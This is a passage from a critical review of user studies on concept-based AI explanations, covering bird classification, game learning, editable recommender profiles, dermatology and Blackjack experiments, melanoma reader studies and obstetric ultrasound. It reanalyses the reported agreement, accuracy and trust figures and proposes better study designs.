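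The 18 participants were mostly graduate students in machine learning, so they count as lay people in bird identification. They made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept or reject the classifier's original label, which was right about half the time. Participants with a fixed explanation were right 72.7% of the time and those who could choose the patches 73.6%, a difference that was not significant. When the original label was wrong, both groups rejected it only about 60% of the time.

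The results differ according to how the classifier responded to the user's choices:

| Original label | What happened after the user chose patches | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Label stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Label changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Label stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Label changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Label changed to the right one | 65.4% |

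People seem to have treated a stable label as a sign that it was correct. This helped when the classifier was right, but when it stayed wrong, they did barely better than chance. The table does not prove that stability caused the difference, because the photographs on which a classifier stays wrong may also be harder for people. Editable concepts carry the same risk, because a user who fixes a wrong reading and sees the label stay the same may take this as confirmation, even if another undetected error is keeping the label wrong.

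Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of improvement. The birds were already large and centred, so the classifier rarely needed help finding them, and it often could not identify the bird whichever patches it used. As with the email model, users may therefore have had little to gain from their edits.

### Learning a game from concept explanations

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, tested whether concept explanations could teach people to play a game. They recruited 75 novices for the board game Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with 15 people in each group. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained program play, and then played three more without help. The outcome was the change in their score, so the study measured learning rather than how well people made decisions with a model's help.

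While watching the game, some groups of participants saw concept-based reasons for each move, such as taking control of the centre or blocking the opponent's win. Others saw only the move, the move with numerical values for all the alternatives, or no information beyond the game.

| What participants saw | Change in Connect 4 score | Change in Lunar Lander score |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | −0.04 | −0.05 |
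| The move | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| The move and numerical values | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Concepts from expert rules | +0.26 | not tested |
| Concepts chosen by the new system | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| The system's concepts, filtered and grouped | not tested | +0.16 |

In Connect 4, people who saw the system's concepts improved significantly more than the three groups without concepts. They did about as well as people who saw concepts from expert rules, even though the system chose the wrong explanation about 14% of the time.

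In Lunar Lander, the full list of concepts did not help. It changed many times a second and often repeated itself, because almost every action slows the spacecraft. People improved only when the researchers kept just the concepts that mattered at that moment and merged repeated explanations. The type of concept stayed the same, so the improvement came from giving people less to read, which fits Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that people struggled to use long lists.

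The scoring favoured the concept groups, however, because their explanations named the goals that earned points. In Connect 4, a player earned 10 points for a winning move, 5 for blocking the opponent's win and 1 each for taking the centre or making three in a row, and the researchers divided the total by the number of moves. A participant who learned to take the centre could therefore raise her score without winning more games. People who saw only moves or numbers had to work out for themselves what earned points.

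Das and colleagues nevertheless avoided a problem that affected the sparrow experiment, because their participants played alone and so could not score well by copying the model. Asking participants whether they had improved would have been a poor substitute for this test, since participants in every group tended to agree that their play had improved, including groups whose scores had not.

### Editing a profile of one's own interests

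*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) studies a task in which the right answer depends on the user, unlike in the sparrow and email experiments. The system recommends texts such as scientific papers and describes each user by a short list of concepts taken from documents they have read. Users can mark concepts as wanted or unwanted, and can add, remove or rename them. The system then re-ranks its recommendations.

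The profile works as a concept bottleneck. The system assigns sentences from the user's documents to the concepts they match best, then represents each concept by a weighted average of its sentences. Two people with the same concept in their profiles can therefore get different recommendations. If a user rejects "image recognition", the system ignores the sentences assigned to it when ranking new papers. The researchers wanted the profile to be readable but did not aim to make the whole model transparent.

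Mysore and colleagues first simulated edits and then ran a study with real users, who improved their recommendations by editing their profiles. This result is more favourable than the one for sparrows, probably in part because the tasks differ. Lay people may misjudge whether a bird has a crested head, but they know best whether they want to read about image recognition. They can also judge the new recommendations directly, whereas the sparrow participants never learned whether an edit had brought them closer to the right answer.

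Editing takes effort even when people know the right values. Mysore, Dhanania and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search*, therefore built a search system that asks for the user's control only when it estimates that a query needs personalising. The idea resembles the deferring model of Pugnana and colleagues, but this system's editable memory was also tested in a user study. *CLEAR* (2026) addresses a later step, getting edits to take effect in a working recommender, and reports randomised evidence that several parts of the system help deliver what users ask for when they add an interest. Delivering a requested topic does not necessarily improve a decision, because the original recommendations might have served the user better.

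## Parallel studies of dermatology clinicians and lay Blackjack players

The experiments on sparrows and emails included no domain experts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* reports two studies of people using an editable concept bottleneck model, one with dermatology clinicians and one with lay people playing Blackjack. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025), describes the same studies in more detail, so readers can check some of the paper's figures against it.

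### Skin lesions and playing cards

The twelve clinicians were doctors, consultants and trainees working in Wales. Each diagnosed the same ten photographs. Five showed malignant melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and five showed seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth). The screen showed the model's diagnosis and its readings for 22 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "dome-shaped". Clinicians could move a slider for each concept between 0 (absent) and 1 (present), and the model recomputed its diagnosis after each change. Six of the clinicians also saw a saliency map for each concept.

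The model was right on 88.5% of its test photographs but on only seven of the ten in the study, so any finding about its errors is based on three photographs. Furby trained it to separate malignant from benign skin disease in general, but gave its two outputs the more specific names "malignant melanoma" and "seborrhoeic keratosis", because a doctor would not normally tell a patient only that a lesion is malignant or benign.

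In the lay study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 15 games of Blackjack. They played the first without help. In the other 14, a model used a picture of the cards to suggest whether to take another card ("hit"), stop ("stand") or give up the hand for a smaller loss ("surrender"). Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The researchers scored each move against a published strategy guide, since winning depends partly on luck.

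Half of the players had an accurate model, which chose the right move for 98.9% of test hands. The other half had a degraded one, which managed 81.3%. To produce it, the researchers trained a model on cards whose aces and sevens had a different design, then gave it ordinary cards, on which it often misread aces and sevens. For each model, there were four groups of 13 players:

- The first saw only the suggested move.
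- The second also saw three of the model's concepts.
- The third saw all the concepts and could change them with sliders.
- The fourth had the sliders and saliency maps.

The clinicians had no equivalent of the first two groups. Everyone in the medical study had the label, the concepts and the sliders.

### Correcting the model and exploring it

Seven of the twelve clinicians moved at least one slider, as did 23 of the 52 Blackjack players who had sliders. The researchers divided these interventions into two types. An "error correction" changed a concept only once for a given case and left it near one end of the scale (at most 0.1 or at least 0.9). Every other intervention was a "feature adjustment", and the researchers took these as a sign that the person was unsure or wanted to see how the model would respond.

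| Group | Cases edited | Edits | "Error corrections" | "Feature adjustments" | Edits that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, sliders only | 27 | 82 | 48 | 34 | 12 |
| Clinicians, sliders and saliency maps | 5 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| Players with the accurate model | 20 | 84 | 11 | 73 | 13 |
| Players with the degraded model | 40 | 159 | 72 | 87 | 16 |

The terms "error correction" and "feature adjustment" describe how people moved the sliders, not whether the model had been wrong. A clinician who moves a correct reading from 1 to 0 has made an "error correction", while one who fixes a wrong reading in two steps has made two "feature adjustments". Still, the distinction seems to be related to the model's accuracy. Players with the accurate model had almost nothing to correct, and only 13% of their edits counted as error corrections, compared with 45% for players with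 the degraded model.

The clinicians with saliency maps made far fewer edits than those without. In the five cases they edited, they typically moved one slider and then put it back. The paper's explanation is that they learned enough about the model from the maps. But two clinicians together made almost 60 of the 93 edits. Without those two, the counts would be roughly 22 and 11, a gap that could easily come from differences between a handful of people.

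Clinicians made two or three edits on their first photograph and fewer on the next few. Players also made fewer edits over time to concepts the model had identified correctly, but those with the degraded model kept making about two edits per hand to its errors. The researchers interpret the decline as people learning how the model works and needing to test it less. They acknowledge that the novelty may also have worn off, although that would not explain why players kept correcting errors.

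### Agreement with the model

The researchers measured trust by participants' agreement with the model. An editable model complicates this measure because it can show several labels for one case. The paper's "overall" agreement counts a match with any of those labels.

| Cases | Agreed with the first label | Agreed with the last label | Agreed with any label shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, not edited | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
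| Clinicians, edited | 65.6% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| Players, not edited | 77.1% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Players, edited | 76.7% | 83.3% | 86.7% |

Extra labels can raise the figures in the last column but not lower them. The clinicians had only two diagnoses to choose from, so once an edit flipped the model's label, they were certain to agree with one of its two labels. They agreed with the model's last label in 21 of 32 edited cases, the same number as with its first. The researchers nevertheless describe the clinicians' rise from 65.6% to 78.1% as an increase in trust.

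The same scoring produced the lay study's main finding about interventions, that they increase agreement (p = .041). On the first label, which is the fair comparison, players agreed with the model about equally often whether they edited (76.7%) or not (77.1%). Agreement with the last label was higher, at 83.3%, but that is hard to interpret as trust. Furby expected participants to keep editing until they agreed with the model's output, and a player could reach agreement without changing her mind by moving the sliders until the model suggested the move she already had in mind.

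The clinicians' lower agreement on edited cases does not depend on the scoring, because it appears on the first label. The researchers conclude that interventions helped clinicians calibrate their trust, because the 65.6% agreement on edited cases is close to the model's 70% accuracy, while the 81.8% agreement on unedited cases suggests too much trust. But clinicians chose which cases to edit. A clinician looking at ten photographs might doubt the model on three and move sliders only for those. If she rejected its diagnosis on two of the three and accepted it on the other seven, her agreement would be 33% on the edited cases and 100% on the rest, even if the sliders had no effect on her.

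The comparison with the model's 70% accuracy has a similar problem, because that figure covers all ten photographs. If clinicians edited mostly when the model was wrong, it was right more than 70% of the time on the cases they did not edit, and agreeing with it on 82% of those need not be overtrust. Even matching percentages would not prove good calibration, since people could still be agreeing with the model on cases it got wrong.

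The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of .03 suggests. That value comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .06. The reported value is about what one gets by treating the 120 judgements as independent, but they came from only twelve people, four of whom supplied 27 of the 32 edited cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Accuracy of the clinicians

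The clinicians diagnosed 78.3% of the photographs correctly, about eight percentage points more than the model. The study had no unaided group, so the clinicians might have scored just as well without the model.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of the clinicians' accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong. The model was right in 84 of the 120 judgements. The clinicians agreed with its first label 93 times and were correct 94 times. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, a clinician who disagreed with a wrong label was correct. The clinicians must therefore have been correct in about 90% of the cases that the model got right and about half of those it got wrong. These figures are approximate because the totals are inconsistent by one judgement. At those rates, clinicians would be about three percentage points less accurate than the model if it were right 88.5%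 of the time, as it was on its test photographs.

The clinicians recognised 88.3% of the melanomas but only 68.3% of the keratoses, so they missed 7 melanomas and called 19 harmless growths cancer. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors, but doctors may reasonably prefer the second kind, because missing a melanoma is much more dangerous than an unnecessary biopsy.

The seven clinicians who made edits averaged 78.6%, and the five who did not averaged 78.0%. If the reported ± values of 3.4 and 3.7 are standard errors, the 0.6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The data are therefore consistent with either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm, and do not support the paper's statement that interventions "either match or slightly enhance" performance.

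The researchers compared agreement between edited and unedited cases, but compared accuracy between people who ever edited and people who never did. Many of the unedited cases came from clinicians who edited other cases. The researchers argue that clinicians who intervened had better-justified trust because they were also more accurate, but this combines the two results as if they described the same groups.

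Clinicians with saliency maps scored 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for those without. Each group had six people, and the difference was not significant even in a one-sided test (p = .09).

### Accuracy of the Blackjack players

The lay study had a label-only condition but no proper unaided one. Players chose the right move 74.4% of the time without help, but everyone played this unaided game first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice.

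| What players saw | Accurate model | Degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and three concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders: people who never edited | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Move, all concepts and sliders: people who edited | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and saliency maps: people who never edited | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and saliency maps: people who edited | 83.4% | 86.6% |

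Players who saw three concepts did significantly better than those who saw only the suggested move (p = .042). Their lead was 6.4 points with the accurate model and 3.3 with the degraded one. This is the best evidence in either study that concepts improved decisions, because it comes from a comparison with label-only support, but it is not strong. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided p-value would be about .08. In the sparrow and email experiments, which had much larger groups, fixed concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy over the label alone.

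The sliders brought no clear further gain. Comparing people who edited concepts with those who didn't gave p-values of .27 across all groups and .195 among those with sliders. With the accurate model, players with sliders scored at least four points lower than those who saw three fixed concepts. Furby suggests that edits may have misled them, since overwriting a concept removes the model's original reading, which had indicated its confidence. But players with sliders also saw more concepts, so the study can't separate the effect of editing from that of a longer list.

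None of the groups with the accurate model came close to the model's 98.9% accuracy. Players had their own strategies, and some said the model's advice did not fit them. They also had little reason to surrender because no money was at stake. In most groups, nobody surrendered when the guide recommended it. Some of the choices counted as errors were therefore differences in playing style.

The thesis reveals several problems with the published figures:

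- The agreement section gives the two Blackjack models' accuracy as 99.8% and 96.4%. Those are their concept accuracies. Their label accuracies were 98.9% and 81.3%, so players' agreement with the degraded model (74.6%) was about 7 points below its accuracy, not 22.
- The accuracy table has rows that appear to average all groups with the accurate model and all groups with the degraded one. They are identical to the rows for the two groups that saw only the suggested move.
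- The table gives 83.3% for people who edited and 84.7% for people who didn't. The four subgroups of editors all scored above 83.3%, so that cannot be their average. The two rows are probably swapped, which would put the editors slightly ahead.
- A table in the thesis breaks accuracy down by Blackjack skill. For the accurate model, it puts every skill level at 89% or higher, whereas most groups in the main table scored between 83% and 87%. The two tables cannot both be right, so the finding that skill made no significant difference is unreliable.

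These errors do not change the overall result for interventions, because the difference between editors and others is small and non-significant in either direction. However, they make the combined rows less trustworthy than the rows for individual groups.

### Why better concepts did not produce better diagnoses

The researchers also checked whether edits improved the model. They compared its concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. When clinicians had only sliders, their edits increased precision (the share of concepts marked present that were present) and maintained or increased recall (the share of present concepts that were marked), but the model's diagnoses became no more accurate.

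The immediate reason is that only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the diagnosis. The label predictor combines all 22 readings, and clinicians changed between two and three concepts in a typical edited case. As in the invented sparrow example, an accurate correction may not change the label.

There was also little room for improvement. If the model was right on 70% of the 32 edited cases, about 22 diagnoses were already correct, and edits could only leave them unchanged or make them wrong. A better list of concepts might have helped in the other ten or so cases.

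The researchers conclude that the model and the clinicians rely on different concepts. This is plausible, especially because the model had learned to separate malignant from benign disease in general. The features that matter for that task may differ from those that distinguish a melanoma from a keratosis, which is what the clinicians were thinking about. But the result would also occur if the 22 concepts didn't contain enough information to tell the two conditions apart. The researchers could test this by giving the model the recorded values of all 22 concepts for the ten photographs. If it still misdiagnosed three of them, even careful editing of the concepts could not have corrected those errors.

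A clinician exploring the model may set "ulcer" to 0.6 to see what happens, without claiming that the lesion is 60% ulcerated. The label predictor learned from recorded concept values, which are all 0 or 1, so its response to intermediate values may not mean much. Counting these exploratory edits as attempted corrections makes interventions look less effective than they might be when users are trying to correct the model.

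In Blackjack, concepts determine labels much more closely. The strategy guide bases the best move on the total, the ace and the dealer's card, so a model that identifies these correctly has enough information to choose the move. When players edited the degraded model's concepts, precision rose by 15 to 20 points, and the model's suggestions stayed as accurate or improved, at least for the first four edits; few players made more. The accurate model's concepts were already nearly perfect, and edits mostly made both the concepts and the suggestions worse.

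### Noticing what was wrong with the degraded model

The lay study also produced some indirect evidence about whether players could detect bias in the model. Players could write comments about the model at the end, and Furby counted how many had identified its fault.

The degraded model misread both aces and sevens, and no player identified the whole fault. Of the 26 players who used this model with sliders, 12 identified part of the fault, compared with 4 of the 26 without sliders. One player who saw only the suggested moves worked out that the model always seemed to count an ace as 1. Others noticed that it added up the cards wrongly but did not find out why.

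The difference is large for such small groups, and it fits the earlier evidence that people notice a fault more easily when they can see the relevant concept. Again, the players with sliders could see every concept and the others at most three, so the full list may have mattered more than the sliders. Comments were also voluntary, so a player who noticed the fault but left the box empty was counted as having missed it, and players who had spent time moving sliders may have had more to write about. The coding is puzzling in places, because six players with the accurate model were counted as having fully identified its bias, although the researchers had not given it one.

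### Questionnaire ratings

Both groups rated the explanations they saw on the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire about how well explanations help people understand causes. Participants rate ten statements, such as "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the total divided by the maximum of 50, so it ranges from 0.20 to 1. Someone who answers "neutral" throughout gets 0.60.

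The clinicians averaged 0.68, which the paper describes as average for the scale, and the players averaged 0.75. Clinicians with sliders alone scored 0.68, and those with saliency maps scored 0.67. One clinician was unsure what "explanations" referred to and so marked most statements as neutral. In their comments, one third of the clinicians questioned the usefulness or meaning of the concepts. Some of the ratings may reflect confusion about the questionnaire as well as opinions about the model.

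The players' ratings barely depended on whether they had received an explanation. With the accurate model, people who saw only the suggested move gave an overall score of 0.74, the same as both groups with sliders, and people who saw three concepts gave 0.78. On the statement "I understood the explanations", the two groups without an explanation averaged 4.08 and 4.15, compared with 4.08 to 4.31 for the groups that had one. Players may have taken the suggested move itself as an explanation, or they may have meant that the game and the screen were easy to follow.

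In the published table, players who edited concepts gave lower scores (0.70) than players who had sliders but did not use them (0.76). However, the second group's column is an exact copy of the column for one of the eight original groups. The averages of the four slider groups imply a true figure of about 0.79, so the gap is probably larger than the table suggests. On the statement about inconsistencies, editors averaged 2.96 and the others about 3.9, by a similar calculation. Editing may have exposed inconsistencies that other players never saw, or the players who used the sliders may have done so because they had already noticed something odd. Clinicians' scores barely differed, at 0.68 for editors and 0.67 for the rest.

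### Why the two studies cannot isolate expertise

The researchers found that interventions were associated with lower agreement with the model among clinicians and higher agreement among players. They suggest that the clinicians used the model purely as a second opinion, whereas lay people may follow it when they are unsure, which would be worrying if non-experts used such models. Fair scoring removes part of this difference, since players agreed with the model's first label equally often with and without interventions. The remaining difference could have many causes other than expertise.

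| | Clinicians | Blackjack players |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Diagnose a lesion from one photograph | Choose the best move in a card game |
| Possible answers | 2 | 3 |
| Concepts | Clinical signs, some open to judgement | Facts about the cards |
| Model's label accuracy | 70% on the study's photographs | 98.9% or 81.3% on test hands |
| Conditions | Sliders for everyone | With and without concepts and sliders |
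| Participants | 12 | 104 |

The most important difference between the two studies may be in their concepts. Almost anybody can add up a hand of cards, so the players could fully check the model's concepts even if they did not know the best strategy. Someone without medical training would find it much harder to judge whether a lesion is a plaque. The Blackjack results are therefore weak evidence of how lay people would cope with the dermatology model, and weaker still of how they would compare with dermatologists.

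The setting also limited how clinicians could use their expertise. They had no patient history, additional views or high-quality diagnostic images of the kind they might use at work, and several said it was hard to diagnose without them. In a clinic, experts might depend less on the model or find its concepts easier to judge.

### A design that could compare lay people with experts

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to give both groups the same photographs, model and displays. Within each group, they would randomly assign people to work unaided, with only the model's label, with fixed concepts or with editable concepts. The photographs would include many that the model gets right and many that it gets wrong, so that the results for its errors don't depend on three or four images.

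The main outcome would then be the difference between two benefits:

(E₂ − E₁) − (L₂ − L₁),

where E is the experts' accuracy, L is the lay participants' accuracy, 1 stands for the label alone and 2 for the label with concepts. Suppose that concepts raise experts from 80% to 82% and lay people from 60% to 68%. The result is 2 − 8 = −6, so lay people gain six points more from the concepts, although experts remain far more accurate. Comparing only the final scores of 82% and 68% would show that dermatologists are better at dermatology, which nobody doubts.

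Researchers should calculate this separately for the model's correct and incorrect labels. Concepts might help experts reject wrong labels while making lay people more willing to accept every label. If the model is usually right, both effects could raise overall accuracy by similar amounts.

As a further safeguard against earlier doubt, which makes the clinicians' edits hard to interpret, participants could record a diagnosis and their confidence before seeing the model's output. The software could then offer sliders on a random half of the photographs. Comparing all photographs that had sliders with all that did not, whether or not participants used them, would show the effect of being able to edit, because doubt could not influence which photographs had sliders.

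Such a study would need many more clinicians. Individual accuracies in the dermatology study had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If that held for every group, the difference between benefits would have a standard error of about 16.6/√n, with n people in each of the four groups compared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, researchers would need about 87 people per group, or about 170 clinicians for two of the four displays. They could use fewer if each person diagnosed more photographs, or saw some cases with concepts and some without.

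Dermatologists can both recognise a plaque and tell which disease it suggests. To help separate the effects of these two abilities, researchers could add a third group of lay participants who are taught to recognise the 22 concepts but not taught any diagnoses. If this group benefited much more than untrained lay participants, a short course in the concepts might be enough to make such a model useful to non-dermatologists.

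## Studies of clinicians using concept explanations

Unlike the skin-lesion study, several larger medical experiments have a label-only condition. They are reader studies, in which clinicians interpret ("read") a fixed set of cases under different conditions. In the fullest version, each clinician diagnoses the cases first unaided, later with the AI's answer, and finally with the answer and an explanation.

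Each clinician is compared with herself, so differences in skill between groups cannot distort the result. This matters when only a few dozen doctors take part. The weakness is that everyone usually completes the rounds in the same order.

### What a fixed order does to the results

If everyone sees the explanation last, the change in accuracy from the previous round is the sum of the explanation's effect and the effect of extra practice. A rise from 72% to 75% could mean that the explanation added three points and practice added none, or that practice added four and the explanation reduced accuracy by one. If people are bored by the third round, their accuracy may also fall, making the explanation look less helpful than it is.

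Researchers can separate the two by reversing the order for a random half of the clinicians. In that half, the round with the explanation comes first, so its lead over the other round is e − p. The average of the two leads is

((e + p) + (e − p)) / 2 = e.

This works only if practice helps equally in both orders and the explanation doesn't affect later readings done without it. A doctor who has seen a lesion with an explanation may remember what the AI pointed out when the same lesion appears without one.

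Using different cases for the two conditions reduces that problem. In *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020), 16 clinicians judged ten cases, half with only the model's prediction and half with an added explanation, and the order of the two halves was randomized. The explanation traced the reasoning of a probability model, so the results are only weak evidence about concept explanations. The study also used only cases that the model got right, so it could not test overreliance. But it shows that the order can be varied even with a small group of clinicians.

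### A melanoma model that counts features

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, used a fixed order. Their model separates melanomas from nevi (ordinary moles) in magnified photographs of the skin. It first looks for features that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion. If it detects at least two of ten melanoma features, it diagnoses melanoma. The model is therefore a concept bottleneck model with a very simple label predictor:

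melanoma if c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀ ≥ 2,

where each c is 1 if the model detects that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

The 116 people who finished the study were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and one specialist nurse. Each judged seven images of melanomas, seven of nevi and one repeat. In the first phase they worked unaided, picking features from the model's list and marking them on the image. In the second phase they saw the model's diagnosis. In the third they also saw the names of the detected features, an outline around the relevant region for each, and a note on whether the evidence was strong. At least two weeks passed between phases, and the researchers did not tell participants that the images were the same.

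The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a clinician diagnosed correctly. It rose from 66.2% unaided to 72.3% with the model's diagnosis. With the explanation added it reached 73.2%, but the extra 0.9 points were not significant (p = .34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. The model alone scored 81% on the test images, so on average the clinicians would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all its diagnoses.

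The explanation slightly increased clinicians' agreement with the model, from 77.1% to 79.5% (p = .009). On images that the model got wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points. The explanation may have increased overreliance, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

### How much confidence and trust rose

Participants rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the AI's on a scale of 1 to 10. The paper reports that the explanation raised confidence by 12.25% (95% interval 9.06 to 15.74) and trust by 17.52% (13.74 to 21.6).

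The average ratings rose much less. Based on the published means, confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image, which can show an increase when nothing has changed overall. For example, if one rating goes from 2 to 4 (+100%) and another from 4 to 2 (-50%), the average change is +25%, although the mean rating is the same. The increases are still statistically clear, but they amount to about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

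It is also doubtful that the extra trust was well placed. In the third phase, the display showed how strong the evidence was, yet average trust was 6.95 when the model's prediction was certain and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

Trust was slightly higher when the model's explanation included the features that the clinician had picked in the first phase. For lesions that both the clinician and the model classified as melanoma, the correlation between trust and this overlap was 0.23. For nevi it was slightly negative, perhaps because the most common explanation for a nevus diagnosis was "melanoma simulator", a label that many participants disagreed with. One of the annotators had used it for most of the nevi in the training data.

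The first phase also tested an assumption behind concept explanations for experts, that professional training lets people check the concepts. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that two clinicians chose for the same image, using a score that is 0 if they share none and 1 if they chose identical sets. Two people who each pick two features and share one would score 0.5. The average was 0.28, about the same as between the clinicians and the model (0.27). Some of the disagreement must come from clinicians who reached different diagnoses and so chose different features. Even so, dermatologists do not seem to identify these features consistently, so if one of them corrected the model's list, a colleague might well disagree with the correction.

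### The eye-tracking study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, with a more favourable result. The analysis covered 76 dermatologists, who each diagnosed eight melanomas and eight nevi, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. The images appeared in the same order both times, and there was no phase without AI. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals for balanced accuracy.

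| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 116 | 76 |
| Images per clinician | 15 | 16 |
| Unaided | 66.2% (63.8–68.7) | not tested |
| With the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% (70.2–74.3) | 79.9% (77.0–82.6) |
| With diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% (71.0–75.3) | 82.7% (80.3–85.0) |
| Gain from the explanation | 0.9 points (p = .34) | 2.8 points (p = .013) |
| Model alone, on its test images | 81% | 86.5% |

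A gain of 2.8 points on 16 images averages less than half an image per dermatologist. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. About two-thirds of the participants had their eyes tracked by webcam, and they gained 3.2 points. The other 25 wore a dedicated device and gained 2.3 points, which was not significant in so small a group.

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why this study found a significant gain and the earlier one didn't: the dermatologists had only one task, without ratings to fill in; the model was more accurate; and the display showed only the explanation the model was most confident about. They say the earlier display showed every predicted feature, however uncertain. That does not quite match the 2024 paper, whose methods section describes showing an uncertain feature only if the model had found no certain one. The 2024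 participants may also have had less to learn from the model's list because they had already searched each lesion for the same features themselves.

However, the difference between the 2024 and 2025 gains may be due to chance. The reported p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly −1 to 3 points for the 2024 gain and 0.6 to 5 points for the 2025 gain, so a true benefit of one or two points would fit both studies.

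Practice may also explain some of the difference between the two phases. The 2025 paper acknowledges that the first reading may have influenced the second, and cites research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That reasonably addresses the concern that participants remembered particular lesions, but not the possibility that they improved with general practice, since they had all worked through 16 cases with this AI before the second phase. The paper also notes that participants may have been more diligent in one phase than in the other.

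The eye tracker counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one point. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, they averaged 14.2 fixations per image without the explanation and 16.7 with it. When they disagreed, they averaged 19.6 without it and 22.7 with it. They evidently did not ignore the longer display, but that display also gave them more to look at, and fixation counts don't measure whether the explanation changed anyone's mind.

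### Features and outlines together

Both displays paired the name of a feature with an outline on the image. This makes sense for doctors, who can check whether the outlined spot really contains black dots. But it makes the effect of the concepts hard to isolate, because the outline alone might have helped. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can credit the 2024 results only to the combination. The third phase of that study also added information about the model's certainty, which clinicians did not have in the second phase.

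To separate these effects, researchers could compare four displays that all show the diagnosis and its certainty. The first would show nothing else, the second would add feature names, the third would add outlines, and the fourth would add both. If clinicians did better with names and outlines than with outlines alone, the names would account for some of the benefit.

The two models also differ in how they produce the diagnosis. The 2024 model computed it from the features. The 2025 model had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that the researchers could train it on images nobody had annotated with features. This probably helped accuracy, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the listed features, and correcting a feature would leave the diagnosis unchanged. The better result therefore comes from a model without a true concept bottleneck.

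For dermatologists, the AI's diagnosis provides most of the benefit, and explanations of this kind add between nothing and a few points. Results for other kinds of explanation are similar. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans under the same three conditions, with a heatmap as the explanation. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when the heatmap was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

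Both melanoma studies also used only lesions that had been suspicious enough for a biopsy, and half of these lesions were melanomas. Most lesions seen in a clinic are plainly harmless, and the doctor knows the patient's history. A small gain on hard cases could disappear in a clinic, or matter a great deal if it came from catching melanomas that doctors would otherwise have missed.

### Usefulness ratings in ultrasound and prostate MRI

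Obstetric ultrasound has produced a more elaborate kind of concept model. A sonographer has to capture standard planes, which are views of the fetus that meet set criteria, so that measurements taken from them are comparable. Lin, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *I saw, I conceived, I concluded*, built a concept bottleneck model that judges whether an image qualifies. It works in three steps:

1. It outlines the relevant anatomy, such as the femur.
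2. From the outlined regions, it predicts properties such as whether the angle is correct, whether the view is symmetrical and how clearly a structure shows on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. From those properties, it decides whether the image is a standard plane.

The outlines are there partly because users had asked for feedback that lets them see where on the image a problem lies, which a number alone can't show.

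In an evaluation of concept explanations for obstetric ultrasound described by Ud Din and colleagues, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found the outlines useful in 72.4% of cases. This is one of the largest groups of clinicians to have judged a concept-based system, and the review rates the study as having a low risk of bias. But the clinicians were giving their opinion of the outlines, and the review lists the study among those that measured understanding and usefulness, not decisions. Clinicians could find an outline useful because it saves them a second look or confirms what they already thought, without judging any image more accurately.

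A prostate MRI study in the same review tested TCAV alongside Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps. In this study and one other, clinicians preferred concept-based methods to such heatmaps for their clinical relevance. This preference doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped radiologists find lesions. Heatmaps may also be a weak baseline, since radiologists in another of the prostate studies rated all the heatmap-style methods poorly and found them difficult to interpret.

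### Whether less experienced clinicians gain more

Sakai, Komatsu and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*, compared three levels of experience directly. Their system looks for 18 named structures, such as the left ventricle and the pulmonary artery, in each frame of an ultrasound video. A network then compresses the detections into two numbers, and the screen plots these as a path that develops over the course of the video. A normal heart traces a large loop. If a vessel is missing or malformed, part of the loop is missing too. An abnormality score measures how much smaller the loop is than the largest one in the test set:

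score = 1 − area / largest area.

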